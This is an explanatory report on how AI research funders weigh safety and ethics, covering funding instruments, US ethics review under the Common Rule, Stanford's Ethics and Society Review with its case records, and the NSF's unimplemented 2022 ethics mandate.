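# Safety and ethics as criteria in AI research funding

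## How AI research is funded and where safety can enter the decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the study and construction of computer systems that recognise images, hold conversations, write software or make plans. It needs salaries, data and a great deal of computing time, and whoever pays for these has a say in what researchers build. Much of the money goes to capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Some goes to safety research, which aims to make them reliable, understandable or less likely to cause harm. Critics, advisory committees and some researchers have pressed funders to consider the possible harm of every project they fund. People disagree about how far funders have done so, and about how much it sets back speed-focused projects, whose value depends mainly on early results or early deployment.

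### Who pays, and for what

Government agencies spend tax money on purposes set by a legislature. Science agencies want new knowledge and trained researchers, while defence and energy departments more often want tools they can use. Agencies pay through grants, which support a line of work and leave researchers fairly free, or through contracts, which buy a particular result. Foundations give away private wealth for a charitable purpose. They expect progress towards that purpose rather than profit, so they can fund subjects that agencies and companies neglect.

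Companies run their own AI laboratories to develop products and get ahead of rivals. They also fund university research, which gives them an early look at results and a chance to hire the students. Equity investors, such as venture capital funds, buy shares in companies and want those shares to rise in value. They choose which companies to fund but rarely which experiments those companies run. A safety problem matters to them mainly because it could hurt their investment through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

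Public agencies normally publish their funding criteria, but a research manager in a company can approve or drop a project in a meeting that has no public record. Evidence about the role of safety in funding decisions therefore comes mostly from public funders, even though private money pays for the most powerful systems.

### From call to award

For example, a university team might want to build a model that uses the audio of emergency calls to recommend where to send the next ambulance. A government agency publishes a call for proposals that sets out the subject, budget, deadline and what applicants must submit, and the team writes a proposal. Agency staff discard applications that are incomplete or off the subject and send the rest to merit review, the expert assessment an agency uses to decide which proposals to fund. Outside specialists read the ambulance proposal, rate it and discuss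 it with a panel, which ranks it against its competitors. A programme officer turns the ranking into a recommendation, a more senior official approves it, and the grants office writes the terms. The agency then pays the grant in instalments, and the team reports on its progress each year.

In the United States, the last of these decisions is now politically disputed. On May 29, 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed rewriting the terms of federal grants. *This Proposed Rule Could Change American Science Forever* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, explains the proposal for lay readers. Vergano (2026), in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say on research*, reported that appointees would have the final say on awards. In September, Congress barred OMB from finalising the rule through December 11, according to *Ask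 Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which opposes the rule. The dispute extends far beyond AI, but if appointees can overrule reviewers, they can also overrule the reviewers' judgments about safety.

### Four points of entry

A **funding gate** is a requirement that applicants must meet before the funder releases any money, whatever the proposal's other merits. Suppose the agency will pay the ambulance team only after an outside panel has accepted its plan for callers with strong accents, whose words the model may get wrong. Stanford University runs a funding gate for some AI grants, and Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain why its designers tied ethics review to funding. Most AI research at the university goes ahead without any ethics review, but its researchers often seek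 funding, which makes a grant "a rare moment of institutional leverage". The grant also comes before the team has settled on its data and methods.

Conferences can impose requirements too, but only after the research is done. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, told authors to discuss the broader impact of their research. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the organisers sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The organisers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

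A **scored criterion** is a quality that reviewers rate and combine with other ratings to rank proposals. Say the agency gives up to 90 points for science and 10 for the handling of wrong recommendations. If the ambulance team earns 85 and 3, and a more careful rival earns 76 and 9, the ambulance team wins by 88 to 85. Strength elsewhere can make up for a weakness in safety, which a gate does not allow. The criterion's wording matters as much as its points. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, scores "broader impacts" beside "intellectual merit". Because funders' criteria of this sort tend to focus on public benefit and societal need, as Prunkl and colleagues observe, applicants have little to gain from volunteering a possible harm.

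A **reserved fund** is money that the funder can spend only on a named subject. For example, the agency might set aside $5 million for research into how dispatch models fail. This would support work that nobody would otherwise have paid for and leave the rest of the agency's budget unchanged. It would also tempt applicants to engage in safety relabelling, which means describing capabilities research as safety research to win money or approval. The ambulance team would be doing this if it renamed its work on accuracy "reliability research" and applied for the money.

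An **award condition** is a duty that the funder writes into the grant or contract and that binds the recipient after the award. The ambulance team might have to report, within thirty days, every call in which its model ranked a cardiac arrest too low, or lose the second year's money. Such a duty has little influence on who wins funding, and its effect depends on whether anyone at the agency reads the reports. Sometimes only the deadline distinguishes an award condition from a funding gate. A required safety plan is a gate if it is due before the first payment and an award condition if it is due by month six.

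### Compliance, safe projects and safety research

People who discuss "safe and ethical AI research" often conflate three properties of a project. A project complies with ethics requirements if it meets a funder's or regulator's rules on how researchers conduct their work and what harm it may cause. It is safe if it does little harm, either while it runs or later through its results. It is safety research if it studies safety. A project can have any one of these properties without the other two.

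A team could train a face-recognition system on public photographs, file every form its university requires, and produce a system that works equally well on all faces. An authoritarian government could still use it to track down dissidents, a danger that Bernstein and colleagues point out even for perfectly unbiased face recognition. The project would comply with the rules, but it would not be safe and it would not study safety. This is a dual-use problem, meaning that the same research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

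Whether a project is safe, whether it follows the rules, and whether it is safety research are separate questions. Suppose a federally funded team puts heart-rate monitors on a dozen volunteers to test a music recommender, and starts a week before its ethics committee has approved the study. The project breaks the rules and isn't safety research, but it is safe, because nobody is harmed and nobody could do much harm with the results. Another team studies how chatbots manipulate people by putting a manipulative chatbot in an online support group without telling the members. This is safety research, but it breaks the rules and hurts people.

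An agency can easily count its compliant projects, because compliance is documented, and its safety-research projects, because a project's topic is usually clear from the abstract. It can hardly count its safe projects, because judging whether a project is safe partly means predicting what other people will do with it.

### Why ordinary ethics review misses most AI work

In the United States, research ethics review usually means review by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks research for risks to its human participants. IRBs work under the Common Rule, a 1991 regulation that federal agencies revised in 2017. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), researchers may not begin covered work until their institution has certified the board's approval. Most AI projects never go through this process.

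The Common Rule applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it leaves out much of the research that companies fund themselves. The research must also involve a human subject, meaning a living individual about whom the researcher gathers information through contact, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) confirms that the rule does not cover data that do not identify people. Bernstein and colleagues report that IRBs such as Stanford's conclude that there is no human subject when the topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour.

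The department's own advisers disagree with that last reading, though this makes less difference than one might expect. *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), by the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), discusses a researcher who collects pictures of faces from websites. The committee thought it a mistake to ask whether each picture is really "about" the person in it. But it accepted that much AI research can fall under the Common Rule's exemptions for reusing identifiable information that is publicly available, or information that the researcher records without identities. It expected boards to class most of the remainder as minimal risk, with a quicker review and no need for consent. It concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data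 it uses.

Even in a full review, the regulation limits which risks a board may weigh against benefits. The board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained". It may count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit to everyone, but not the harm to everyone from using that knowledge. SACHRP pointed out this asymmetry and said it favors AI research, because the most important harms of that research fall on groups.

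In the ambulance project, for example, the team trains its model on ten years of recorded calls that the ambulance service has stripped of names and other identifying details, so no board needs to review the training. This is true even though the model may learn to repeat past delays if dispatchers were slow to send help to one district. Once the team tries the model on live calls, an IRB will examine the danger to those callers, but its remit does not cover what happens if fifty cities buy the system.

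The boundary is a little less strict than it appears in the text. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), the same committee, SACHRP, advised boards to consider direct harm to people who are not participants. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. A board should consider that the study could stigmatise the families of such offenders. The results might also lead the authorities to put those families under surveillance, but that depends on a chain of later decisions, and the committee placed it outside the board's remit.

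There are decent reasons not to give IRBs the wider task. SACHRP acknowledges that some researchers already fault boards for "mission creep", and Prunkl and colleagues cite research showing that boards' verdicts vary widely even on the narrow question of harm to participants. Bernstein and colleagues see some advantage in working outside the regulations, because a complex regulatory framework can turn ethics review into "window dressing". Still, the Common Rule lets a department head extend some or all of its requirements to classes of research that it does not otherwise cover. SACHRP preferred to put the question to the funder, and asked the Secretary of Health for formal guidance so that the department would consider benefits and harms to groups when deciding whether to fund AI projects.

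That was a recommendation, and current policy leans towards lighter review. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule that would broaden exemptions for some low-risk research. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open issue whether the rule adequately protects people whose identifiable data are used in AI development.

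### What would count as evidence of a shift

Statements are the weakest evidence that funders have changed their practices. A strategy, pledge or speech takes little effort and commits nobody to a particular decision. Proposed rules are also weak evidence, even when they look official. The department was only "considering" its revision of the Common Rule, and Congress blocked OMB's grant rule four months after publication. The NSF had copied parts of that rule into its own draft guidance but, according to AIBS, then removed the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal.

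A rule in force is better evidence, because applicants and officials have to act on it. Such a rule can change practice a good deal. After the 2017 revision of the Common Rule, exempt studies at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities rose by 259% between 2016 and 2024, and protocols that needed continuing review fell by 44%, as Kusterbeck reported in the medical trade press. (These figures cover all research with human participants, not only AI research.) But a rule can also have little effect beyond the text that applicants write to comply with it. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanoscience applicants had to list the possible environmental, health and societal impacts of their work. Very few mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Several said afterwards that they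 had felt out of their depth.

Changed award decisions are even stronger evidence. These are cases where a funder refused a proposal, redesigned it or ranked it higher because of safety, and would otherwise have treated it differently. It is hard for an outsider to establish what the funder would otherwise have done. That requires the rankings with and without the safety score, or at least a record of what reviewers demanded and what applicants changed. The approval rate alone is not enough, because a safety review that rejects no proposals may have led applicants to improve every proposal before submitting it, or may have had no effect.

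The strongest evidence that safety affects funding decisions is a rise in the share of the budget spent on safety research, since the funder has given up something else to pay for it. The amount alone can mislead. If an agency raises its spending on safety research from $2 million to $4 million while its whole AI budget grows from $100 million to $300 million, the amount doubles but the share falls from 2% to 1.3%. Relabelling projects as safety research can inflate both figures, so somebody has to read the projects as well as add up the budget lines. A gate or an award condition can also make many capabilities projects more careful without changing the share, so the record of individual decisions is a better test of those two instruments.

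## Stanford's ethics review before grant money is released

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which takes place before grant money is released, has left a fairly detailed record of individual decisions. It covers grants that the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) gives to Stanford faculty. The idea came from a rejected grant application. In *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, published by the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls an email about the rejection in which the philosopher Debra Satz mentioned that institutional review boards (IRBs) leave out risks to society. Bernstein, Satz and two colleagues took the idea to HAI, which began a one-year pilot in spring 2020.

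### From the applicant's statement to the payment

Applicants submit a statement, usually about a page long, with their research proposal. They describe the project's main risks to society, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. For each risk, they propose a principle that anyone in their field should follow and say how they will follow it themselves. Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, a later set of instructions for applicants, gives the example of a sensing algorithm that employers or authoritarian governments might use for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should keep control, so the researchers commit to running the algorithm on the user's own device and keeping all the data there.

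The organisers added the part about principles and commitments after seeing early statements. Bernstein and colleagues explain that applicants had tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, whereas the organisers wanted to know what the applicants would do about it.

HAI first puts proposals through ordinary merit review and picks the ones it would like to fund. Only these go to the ethics panel, so the panel does not have to weigh merit against risk when comparing proposals. The panel's members are Stanford faculty from fields such as anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. At least two of them read each proposal, one from a field close to the project's and one with a different perspective. Each reader writes comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants see the comments but not the ratings or the readers' names.

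The panel then meets to discuss the proposals that caused most concern and decides which teams have to reply. The other teams receive the panel's comments and its recommendation that HAI fund them. Teams that have to reply exchange emails with the panel's chairs, or meet them if the emails aren't resolving the concerns, until the chairs accept their plan for reducing the risks. The chairs can also advise HAI not to fund a project. HAI makes the final decision, and its leadership settles any disagreement that the researchers and the panel cannot resolve.

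### What the panel asked researchers to change

One of the larger projects in the first year brought together six faculty members to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and which students the training data would represent. It also worried that software rewarded for long-term engagement might concentrate on students who were easy to keep engaged and neglect those most likely to drop out, who often come from poorer families. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups of students, and work with experts in educational equity, all of which an outsider could later check.

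Researchers on a smaller project, which measured stress at work, made a weaker promise. They knew that oppressive employers might misuse the technology, but had written only that they would take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The researchers replied with a plan for protecting their data, which did not address what would happen once a company sold the technology. They finally agreed to explain their privacy features, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although it does not bind employers who buy a stress sensor.

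In a third case, a team working on satellite-type sensing for sustainability acknowledged that authoritarian states might use its models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states could already gather better data. The panel pointed out that this was an assumption, and that naming a possible misuse does not prevent it, but let the project through without requiring a reply.

The review can also change what a team studies. Sarah Billington, a professor of civil engineering, wanted to design buildings that sense how their occupants feel and adjust to them. According to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021), the panel worried that employers would use the sensors to monitor their staff, a scenario Billington's team had not thoroughly considered. The team looked for new ways to anonymise the data and expanded its research to ask people how they did and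 did not want their data used.

### The first-year evaluation

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%) to go through at least one further round of review. Three of the seed projects went through several rounds. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind the 35 seed projects and received answers from 23 of the projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, and *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the evaluation, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. Both percentages and their intervals are consistent with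 26 respondents, 15 of whom reported an influence. If nobody in the 12 projects that did not respond had changed anything, the share would fall to about 40%.

It is also unclear how much a "yes" meant in the survey, which suggests that more than half of the projects changed. In follow-up interviews with 16 grantees, only four could name a concrete change, and two of these described significant changes. Six more were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work later. Five said the review had changed nothing, and one said it might have changed something if the team had not already collected its data.

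The respondents' unanimous willingness to repeat the review is weaker evidence of support than it appears. Among researchers whose projects passed without a further round, 37% would do it again only if the funder required it. All the respondents had also just won money from HAI and might well want more, which gave them a reason to answer favourably, though the interviewers came from outside the review and the funding programme. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that some people had applied to HAI because of the ethics review. Their survey also left out the large grants, where the panel had intervened most.

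The panel's written comments are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised an issue that the applicants had missed or left out. To find out whether the projects became safer, someone would have to compare the research plans from before and after review, ideally without knowing which was which, and then check whether the teams kept their promises.

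### Which risks come up

In November 2024, Stanford HAI (2024) described the programme's record to the NSF, which had asked for public comments on research ethics because of a 2022 law. By then, the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers seeking a total of over $67 million. Staff had recorded which risks came up in each project.

| Risk | Share of HAI projects |
|---|---|
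| Bias in data or results | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening of existing inequities | 60% |
| Erosion of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the tool or model | 34% |
| Exclusion of affected communities | 26% |
| User error | 23% |

This list doesn't mention loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down, and it has no category for catastrophes such as mass deaths. The 14 categories that Bernstein and colleagues used in the first year have the same gap. Their example of "harms to society" is job loss from automation. Some extreme dangers may be counted under deliberate misuse, but the figures don't separate chemical weapons from intrusive monitoring by employers.

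The panels were not necessarily careless. HAI mostly funds university projects in areas such as health and education, and a seed grant would not pay for training one of the most powerful AI models, so perhaps few of the proposals posed any risk of catastrophe. The percentages also measure how often a risk came up, not how severe it was, and the application form probably affects them. From the beginning, HAI asked applicants to think about bias and about who was missing from their data. It later gave them a list of the most common risks, which makes those risks likely to come up again. The record is therefore weak evidence of how well such a panel would judge a project that could go catastrophically wrong.

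### The toxicity-prediction project

One project did involve a danger of that kind. A team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts how toxic a new chemical will be, which could help chemists avoid harmful compounds but could also help somebody find them. Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers reversed the purpose of a drug-discovery system and generated more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours.

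The team recognised the problem while using the example risks on the ESR form. It promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel urged the team to do more because the tool would be very attractive to malicious users. The team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. It then voluntarily returned to the ESR for help.

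The ESR had no ready answer, so it started work on one. David Magnus, a bioethicist and one of the review's founders, said that researchers had been asking how to prevent misuse of their technology but "had no idea of what to do". Magnus and a large group of colleagues published a framework in November 2024. They recommend restricting access to risky models, auditing the data behind them, making the models' workings more transparent, and having procedures to stop a project whose risks outweigh its benefits. HAI can now give this advice to later applicants. The review made the toxicity team look for stronger protection, but Stanford HAI does not report which extra safeguards the team finally adopted, so it is unclear how much safer the tool became.

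### Refusals and delays

The panel refused nobody in its first year, partly because the organisers saw refusal as a last resort, though at least one panellist wanted to veto several projects. Margaret Levi, a political scientist and another of the founders, went further in 2021 and said that "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher". In the 2024 submission, Stanford HAI says that the ESR informs the funder when it thinks a project's risks outweigh its benefits, but gives no count of such cases.

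Eleven of the researchers interviewed agreed, to varying degrees, that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of them wanted it to try hard to improve the proposal first. Those who had doubts were mostly engineers. One argued that research with worrying implications can be all the more important to do. A medical researcher questioned how much authority the panel deserved when its members would not take the blame if an approved project went wrong. Bernstein and colleagues answer the worry about academic freedom by noting that researchers can still look for money elsewhere, but this also means that a refusal by HAI would not necessarily stop a dangerous project.

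The review seems to take little time. According to the programme's website, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange between panel and researchers takes one to two weeks. This is the organisers' description rather than a measured average, and a difficult case could take longer. Applicants for HAI's 2026 seed grants had to submit by August 18 and would hear the result in November, so the ethics review accounts for a small part of the wait. Writing the statement is not much work either. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad ways to use its technology.

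The panellists' time is harder to find. Magnus said that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be "quite another" thing from reviewing 35 or 40. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that faculty would have to read only about half as many proposals if staff or junior researchers first filtered out the low-risk ones.

### Does the review become box-ticking?

After several exchanges with Stanford's ethics panel, one researcher, an engineer, felt that the questions "weren't going to change our research design in any way" and that the panel just wanted a response on file. The engineer called the process "busy work" and could not see how it differed from an IRB's.

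The review's founders reply that they run "more of a collaborative than a compliance model", in Levi's words. They want panellists to act as coaches, though they admit that academics tend to behave like reviewers. Because no regulation fixes the procedure, the panel can also drop a question that makes no sense. Panellists asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researchers explained that living near an ice sheet did not mean that a community's sea level would change more, and the panel let the matter go. One of the researchers said that a bureaucracy would have demanded some sort of answer for the form. In Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB*, the founders argue more broadly for a research culture that goes beyond compliance to ethical reflection and action.

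The impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 show what can happen when hardly anyone responds to what researchers write. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found an average length of 169 words. Authors opted out in about 10% of all papers and 25% of theoretical ones, for instance by stating that the section was "not applicable". They used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones. Some took the task seriously, and the longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, ran to more than 4,000 words. In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which asked among other things whether authors had discussed possible negative impacts.

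Ashurst and colleagues blame much of this on weak incentives, but note that the requirement was in its first year and authors had little guidance. Stanford's applicants may also be tempted to play down harm, but reviewers read their statements and can delay their funding if the statements are poor. That scrutiny and the earlier timing ought to make the ESR more effective than the NeurIPS statements, although nobody has compared the two directly.

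The risk of box-ticking may grow as the process matures. Grantees asked for clearer instructions and more examples, and Stanford responded with a table of common risks, each with a sample principle and a sample commitment. The table helps researchers who have never thought about such questions, but it also makes an acceptable answer easy to copy. One social scientist had already warned that statements could become "template-y".

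The review is weakest after HAI has paid out the grant. In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for grantees to report each year on any changes that affected their ethics statements. Stanford HAI's latest call for proposals, *2026 Seed Grants*, requires a final report on the project's findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not require the team to say whether it kept the promises in its ethics statement.

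### The review in 2026 and its imitators

HAI still runs the review. The 2026 call offers about 25 seed grants of up to $75,000 each, and every applicant must include a one-page ESR statement. HAI lists the ethics panel's recommendations among its seven selection criteria, along with novelty and intellectual merit. In the first year's interviews, an engineer worried that the process would turn into a weighted score of scientific merit and "societal good". The new wording sounds closer to such a score, but HAI doesn't publish any weights, and the panel may in practice work as it did before.

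In the first year, 14 of the 35 seed applicants wrote about matters that an IRB would handle, such as participants' consent. The organisers now instruct applicants to omit these and concentrate on what could happen after the research leaves the laboratory.

There is less evidence that other institutions have adopted the review. In 2023, The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, reported that the ESR's staff had begun to expand it beyond HAI and that researchers were requesting reviews voluntarily. Stanford University (2023) stated that several major technology companies were using the ESR as a model. Without the companies' names or their requirements, it is hard to tell whether they withhold money from projects or only borrowed some questions. Microsoft has a research ethics programme that considers effects on communities and societies, but it dates from 2013, and the Stanford group drew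 on it when designing the ESR. James Landay, the computer scientist who approved the pilot for HAI, predicted in 2021 that reviews of this kind would "start to become the norm in AI development".

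## The US National Science Foundation and the ethics mandate of 2022

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the research at American universities, receives more than 40,000 proposals a year and makes about 10,500 awards, according to NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024). Stanford's panel, by comparison, read 41 proposals in its first year. In 2022 Congress told NSF to make applicants address the ethical and social side of their research, and to consider their answers when awarding money. The new instructions were due by August 2024, but NSF does not appear to have issued them.

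### Why "broader impacts" means benefits

NSF reviewers judge proposals on two criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. NSF defines the first as a project's potential to advance knowledge, within its own field or across several, and the second as its potential to benefit society and contribute to "specific, desired societal outcomes".

The agency had one merit review criterion in 1951 and eleven by 1974, according to a timeline in the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026). It adopted the present two in 1997. According to Guston's *Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations"* (2023), the second criterion at first covered links between research and education, the participation of underrepresented groups, research infrastructure, the spread of results, and benefits to society at large. Guston writes that in 2010 Congress, disappointed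 with how the criterion was working, redefined it as a list of national goals such as economic competitiveness, public health, defence and a larger technical workforce.

Everything on either list is something to increase. A team with a new face-recognition method can earn credit for training students and working with a company, but the criterion does not prompt the team to mention people whom the police might wrongly arrest. A reviewer may still bring up that harm. Guston cites the philosopher Adam Briggle, who argued that the criterion frames all impacts as positive even though innovation produces losers as well as winners. (An NSF grant paid for Briggle's work.)

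The criterion emphasizes benefits over harms because it helps to justify public spending. Dan Reed, a former chair of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, calls the betterment of society the ultimate reason for public investment in basic research (Reed (2025), in *Merit Review*). Asking applicants how the public will benefit from their work is reasonable, but a project with large benefits and even larger harms could give an excellent answer.

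### What Congress ordered

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for subsidising American chip factories, also sets policy for NSF. Section 10343 required NSF's director to revise the instructions for proposals by August 9, 2024, so that applicants would have to include ethical and societal considerations wherever these apply. The director would evaluate these considerations, with any relevant input from peer reviewers, and they "shall factor into award decisions, as deemed necessary by the Director".

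Applicants may describe "readily foreseeable or quantifiable" risks to society, including products that could cause significant harm, intentionally or not. They may explain how technical or social measures, or research partners, would reduce those risks. Or they may simply assert that no such risks are apparent.

If the team with the ambulance model applied under these rules, it could write that the model may misjudge callers with strong accents, then describe its tests and its partnership with a patients' group. Or it could write one sentence saying that it foresees no risk. Both answers would satisfy the instruction, although a reviewer could object to the second.

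Guston called the mandate historic, because Congress had never asked NSF to consider such questions across everything it funds, and NSF had never tried. But he quoted the phrase "shall factor into award decisions" without the next six words, which let the director decide whether ethics should count and how much.

Congress drew on several funding instruments but made each of them weak. The required text resembles a funding gate, but a one-line denial is enough to pass it. The evaluation resembles a scored criterion but has no minimum weight. NSF must encourage grant recipients to update their account of the risks in their annual reports, but this is weaker than an award condition because recipients don't have to comply. NSF must also fund research into the ethical implications of its own projects, though the section sets no amount.

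The agency has sometimes gone further in individual cases. Guston recalls that shortly after 2005 it required a planned engineering centre for synthetic biology to add a societal component, which the original proposal lacked, as a condition of funding. This requirement affected a funding decision, but it applied to one large centre, whose plans officials could discuss at length with the organisers.

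### The replies of 2024

In August 2024, the month the instructions were due, NSF sought public advice through its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343*, which contained seven optional questions. The agency asked, for example, which research could cause significant harm, how to balance risks against benefits, and what problems could arise if it changed merit review. The heads of ten directorates and offices signed the request, but they promised only that NSF would use the answers at its discretion to inform future programmes. NSF has since archived the document.

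The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB) wanted NSF to assess ethics outside merit review. *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act* (Seger, 2024) explains that agencies choose panel members for their knowledge of a scientific field, and that these people may lack the expertise to judge ethical, social or security concerns. For example, a panel of machine-learning specialists can tell whether a new training method is likely to work, but may know little about policing or the labour market.

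Section 10343 seems to allow a separate process, since it makes the director responsible for the evaluation and treats the reviewers' views as one input. But the number of proposals would make such a process difficult. If NSF followed Stanford's procedure and examined only the projects it had already decided to fund, with two readers for each, it would need about 21,000 readings a year, not counting any exchanges with the researchers.

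COGR, an association of more than 220 research universities and affiliated institutions, proposed a way to reduce that load in its *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024). NSF would identify its higher-risk programmes and require a detailed assessment only from applicants to those. Everyone else would sign a default statement that they had considered the risks and found none significant, with an optional space for anything unusual. This filter would work well with FASEB's separate process. However, applicants could easily sign a default statement without thinking, so the filter would depend heavily on NSF identifying the right programmes.

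COGR worried that "security risk" could mean either a threat to the nation or a leak of participants' data, and that utilitarian reviewers might rank dangers differently from reviewers who start from duties. It also worried that reviewers might penalise ambitious research because its results are hard to predict. New requirements, it feared, could duplicate existing ones and lead talented scientists to work only with companies, which face fewer rules.

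Its sharpest objection was that researchers cannot predict what an unknown wrongdoer will do with the results of basic research. This is often true of a theorem about learning algorithms, but it is less convincing for research close to a usable tool. While filling in a form, for example, Stanford's toxicity-prediction team recognised how its algorithm could help a poisoner.

### No instructions by late 2026

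The latest full edition of NSF's proposal guide took effect on May 20, 2024 (NSF, 2024), less than three months before the deadline. That December the agency published a draft of the next edition. COGR, which had written to NSF about ethics two months earlier, commented on the draft in February 2025. COGR's *Response for Comment Request* (2025) covers details as small as when equipment must carry the NSF logo, so COGR would probably have noticed an ethics requirement, but the response does not mention one.

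NSF never put that edition into force. In December 2025 it deferred the new guide because the White House had ordered a revision of the government-wide rules for grants, and it issued a *Policy Notice* (2025) as a stopgap. The notice implements other parts of the CHIPS and Science Act but does not mention Section 10343. Universities that host Confucius Institutes, which are linked to the Chinese government, cannot receive NSF money without a waiver. Universities must also report foreign funding of $50,000 or more from countries of concern, and researchers must take training in research security.

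In June 2026 NSF proposed replacing the whole guide with a new version built from the December 2024 draft. It planned one more round of comments and hoped to issue the final version early to midway through the fiscal year that began in October (NSF, 2026). *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) and the University of Michigan (2026) list the draft's main changes, and neither includes an ethics requirement. According to *Comments of the American Institute of Biological Sciences* (AIBS, 2026), the merit review section keeps the two criteria, and NSF's own summary lists no significant changes to it. NSF could still add the instruction before it finishes the guide.

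The draft would require applicants to check whether their project involves dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. So NSF is willing to make applicants check for a danger that the White House has identified and ordered agencies to address. Section 10343, by contrast, covers every field but leaves NSF to decide what counts as a foreseeable risk.

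It also leaves the decisive judgments to a director, and NSF had no confirmed director when AIBS wrote in August 2026. Sethuraman Panchanathan resigned in April 2025, and the White House nominated the investor James O'Neill the following March (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). The vacancy may have contributed to the delay but does not fully explain it, because Panchanathan was still in office when the deadline passed and the agency has issued many other rules without a confirmed director.

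One part of the mandate could build on existing programmes. When NSF asked for comments in 2024, it already ran two for research on ethical and societal risks, called Ethical and Responsible Research and Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies. These support people who study ethics but do not require anyone else to consider it.

### The board's review of the two criteria

The National Science Board spent three years reviewing NSF's criteria and published its report in December 2025. It was the first such review since 2011. In *Policy Recommendations*, a summary of the report, the board concluded that both criteria are "appropriate and sufficient" for finding proposals that advance NSF's mission. It also reported that NSF staff do not treat the two criteria equally.

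| Question to NSF staff | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which criterion do you give more weight? | Intellectual merit 61%, both equally 34%, broader impacts 5% |
| Is it clear how to assess intellectual merit? | Yes: 96% |
| Is it clear how to assess broader impacts? | Yes: 53% |

The board's February 2026 presentation gives sample sizes of 204 and 232 for these results. If respondents were typical of the staff, the margin of error on the 61% and the 53% is six to seven percentage points, which is too small to change the overall finding. However, the survey recorded what staff said about their own judgments, not how the criteria affected awards.

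These answers matter for Section 10343 because broader impacts is the obvious place for a question about harm. COGR discussed the new requirement as a possible addition to that part of the proposal. The question would then fall under the criterion that staff weigh less and often find unclear. Neither the board's summary nor its presentation mentions Section 10343, and the presentation lists the CHIPS and Science Act only as a date on a timeline.

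The board recommended that NSF "pursue" renaming the broader impacts criterion "Societal Benefits". It wants applicants to consider the full range of benefits that Congress has listed, especially economic competitiveness and national security. The new name would be more accurate, since the criterion is already defined in terms of benefits. It would also make a discussion of harm look even more out of place, because "impacts" can include bad ones.

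The name has only been proposed so far. NSF (2025) stated that the board would spend the coming year working with the agency's leaders on its recommendations. The University of California (2026) points out that federal law requires NSF to keep intellectual merit and broader impacts as the basis for evaluating proposals, so Congress may need to approve a formal name change.

### Fewer outside reviews

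NSF's management was shortening reviews while the board was asking for fuller and better documented ones. A 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 had left a backlog of proposals, and the agency had to commit as much of its 2026 budget as possible by the end of September. By February 2026 its staff had also fallen to 65% of its level a year earlier, according to Cobb.

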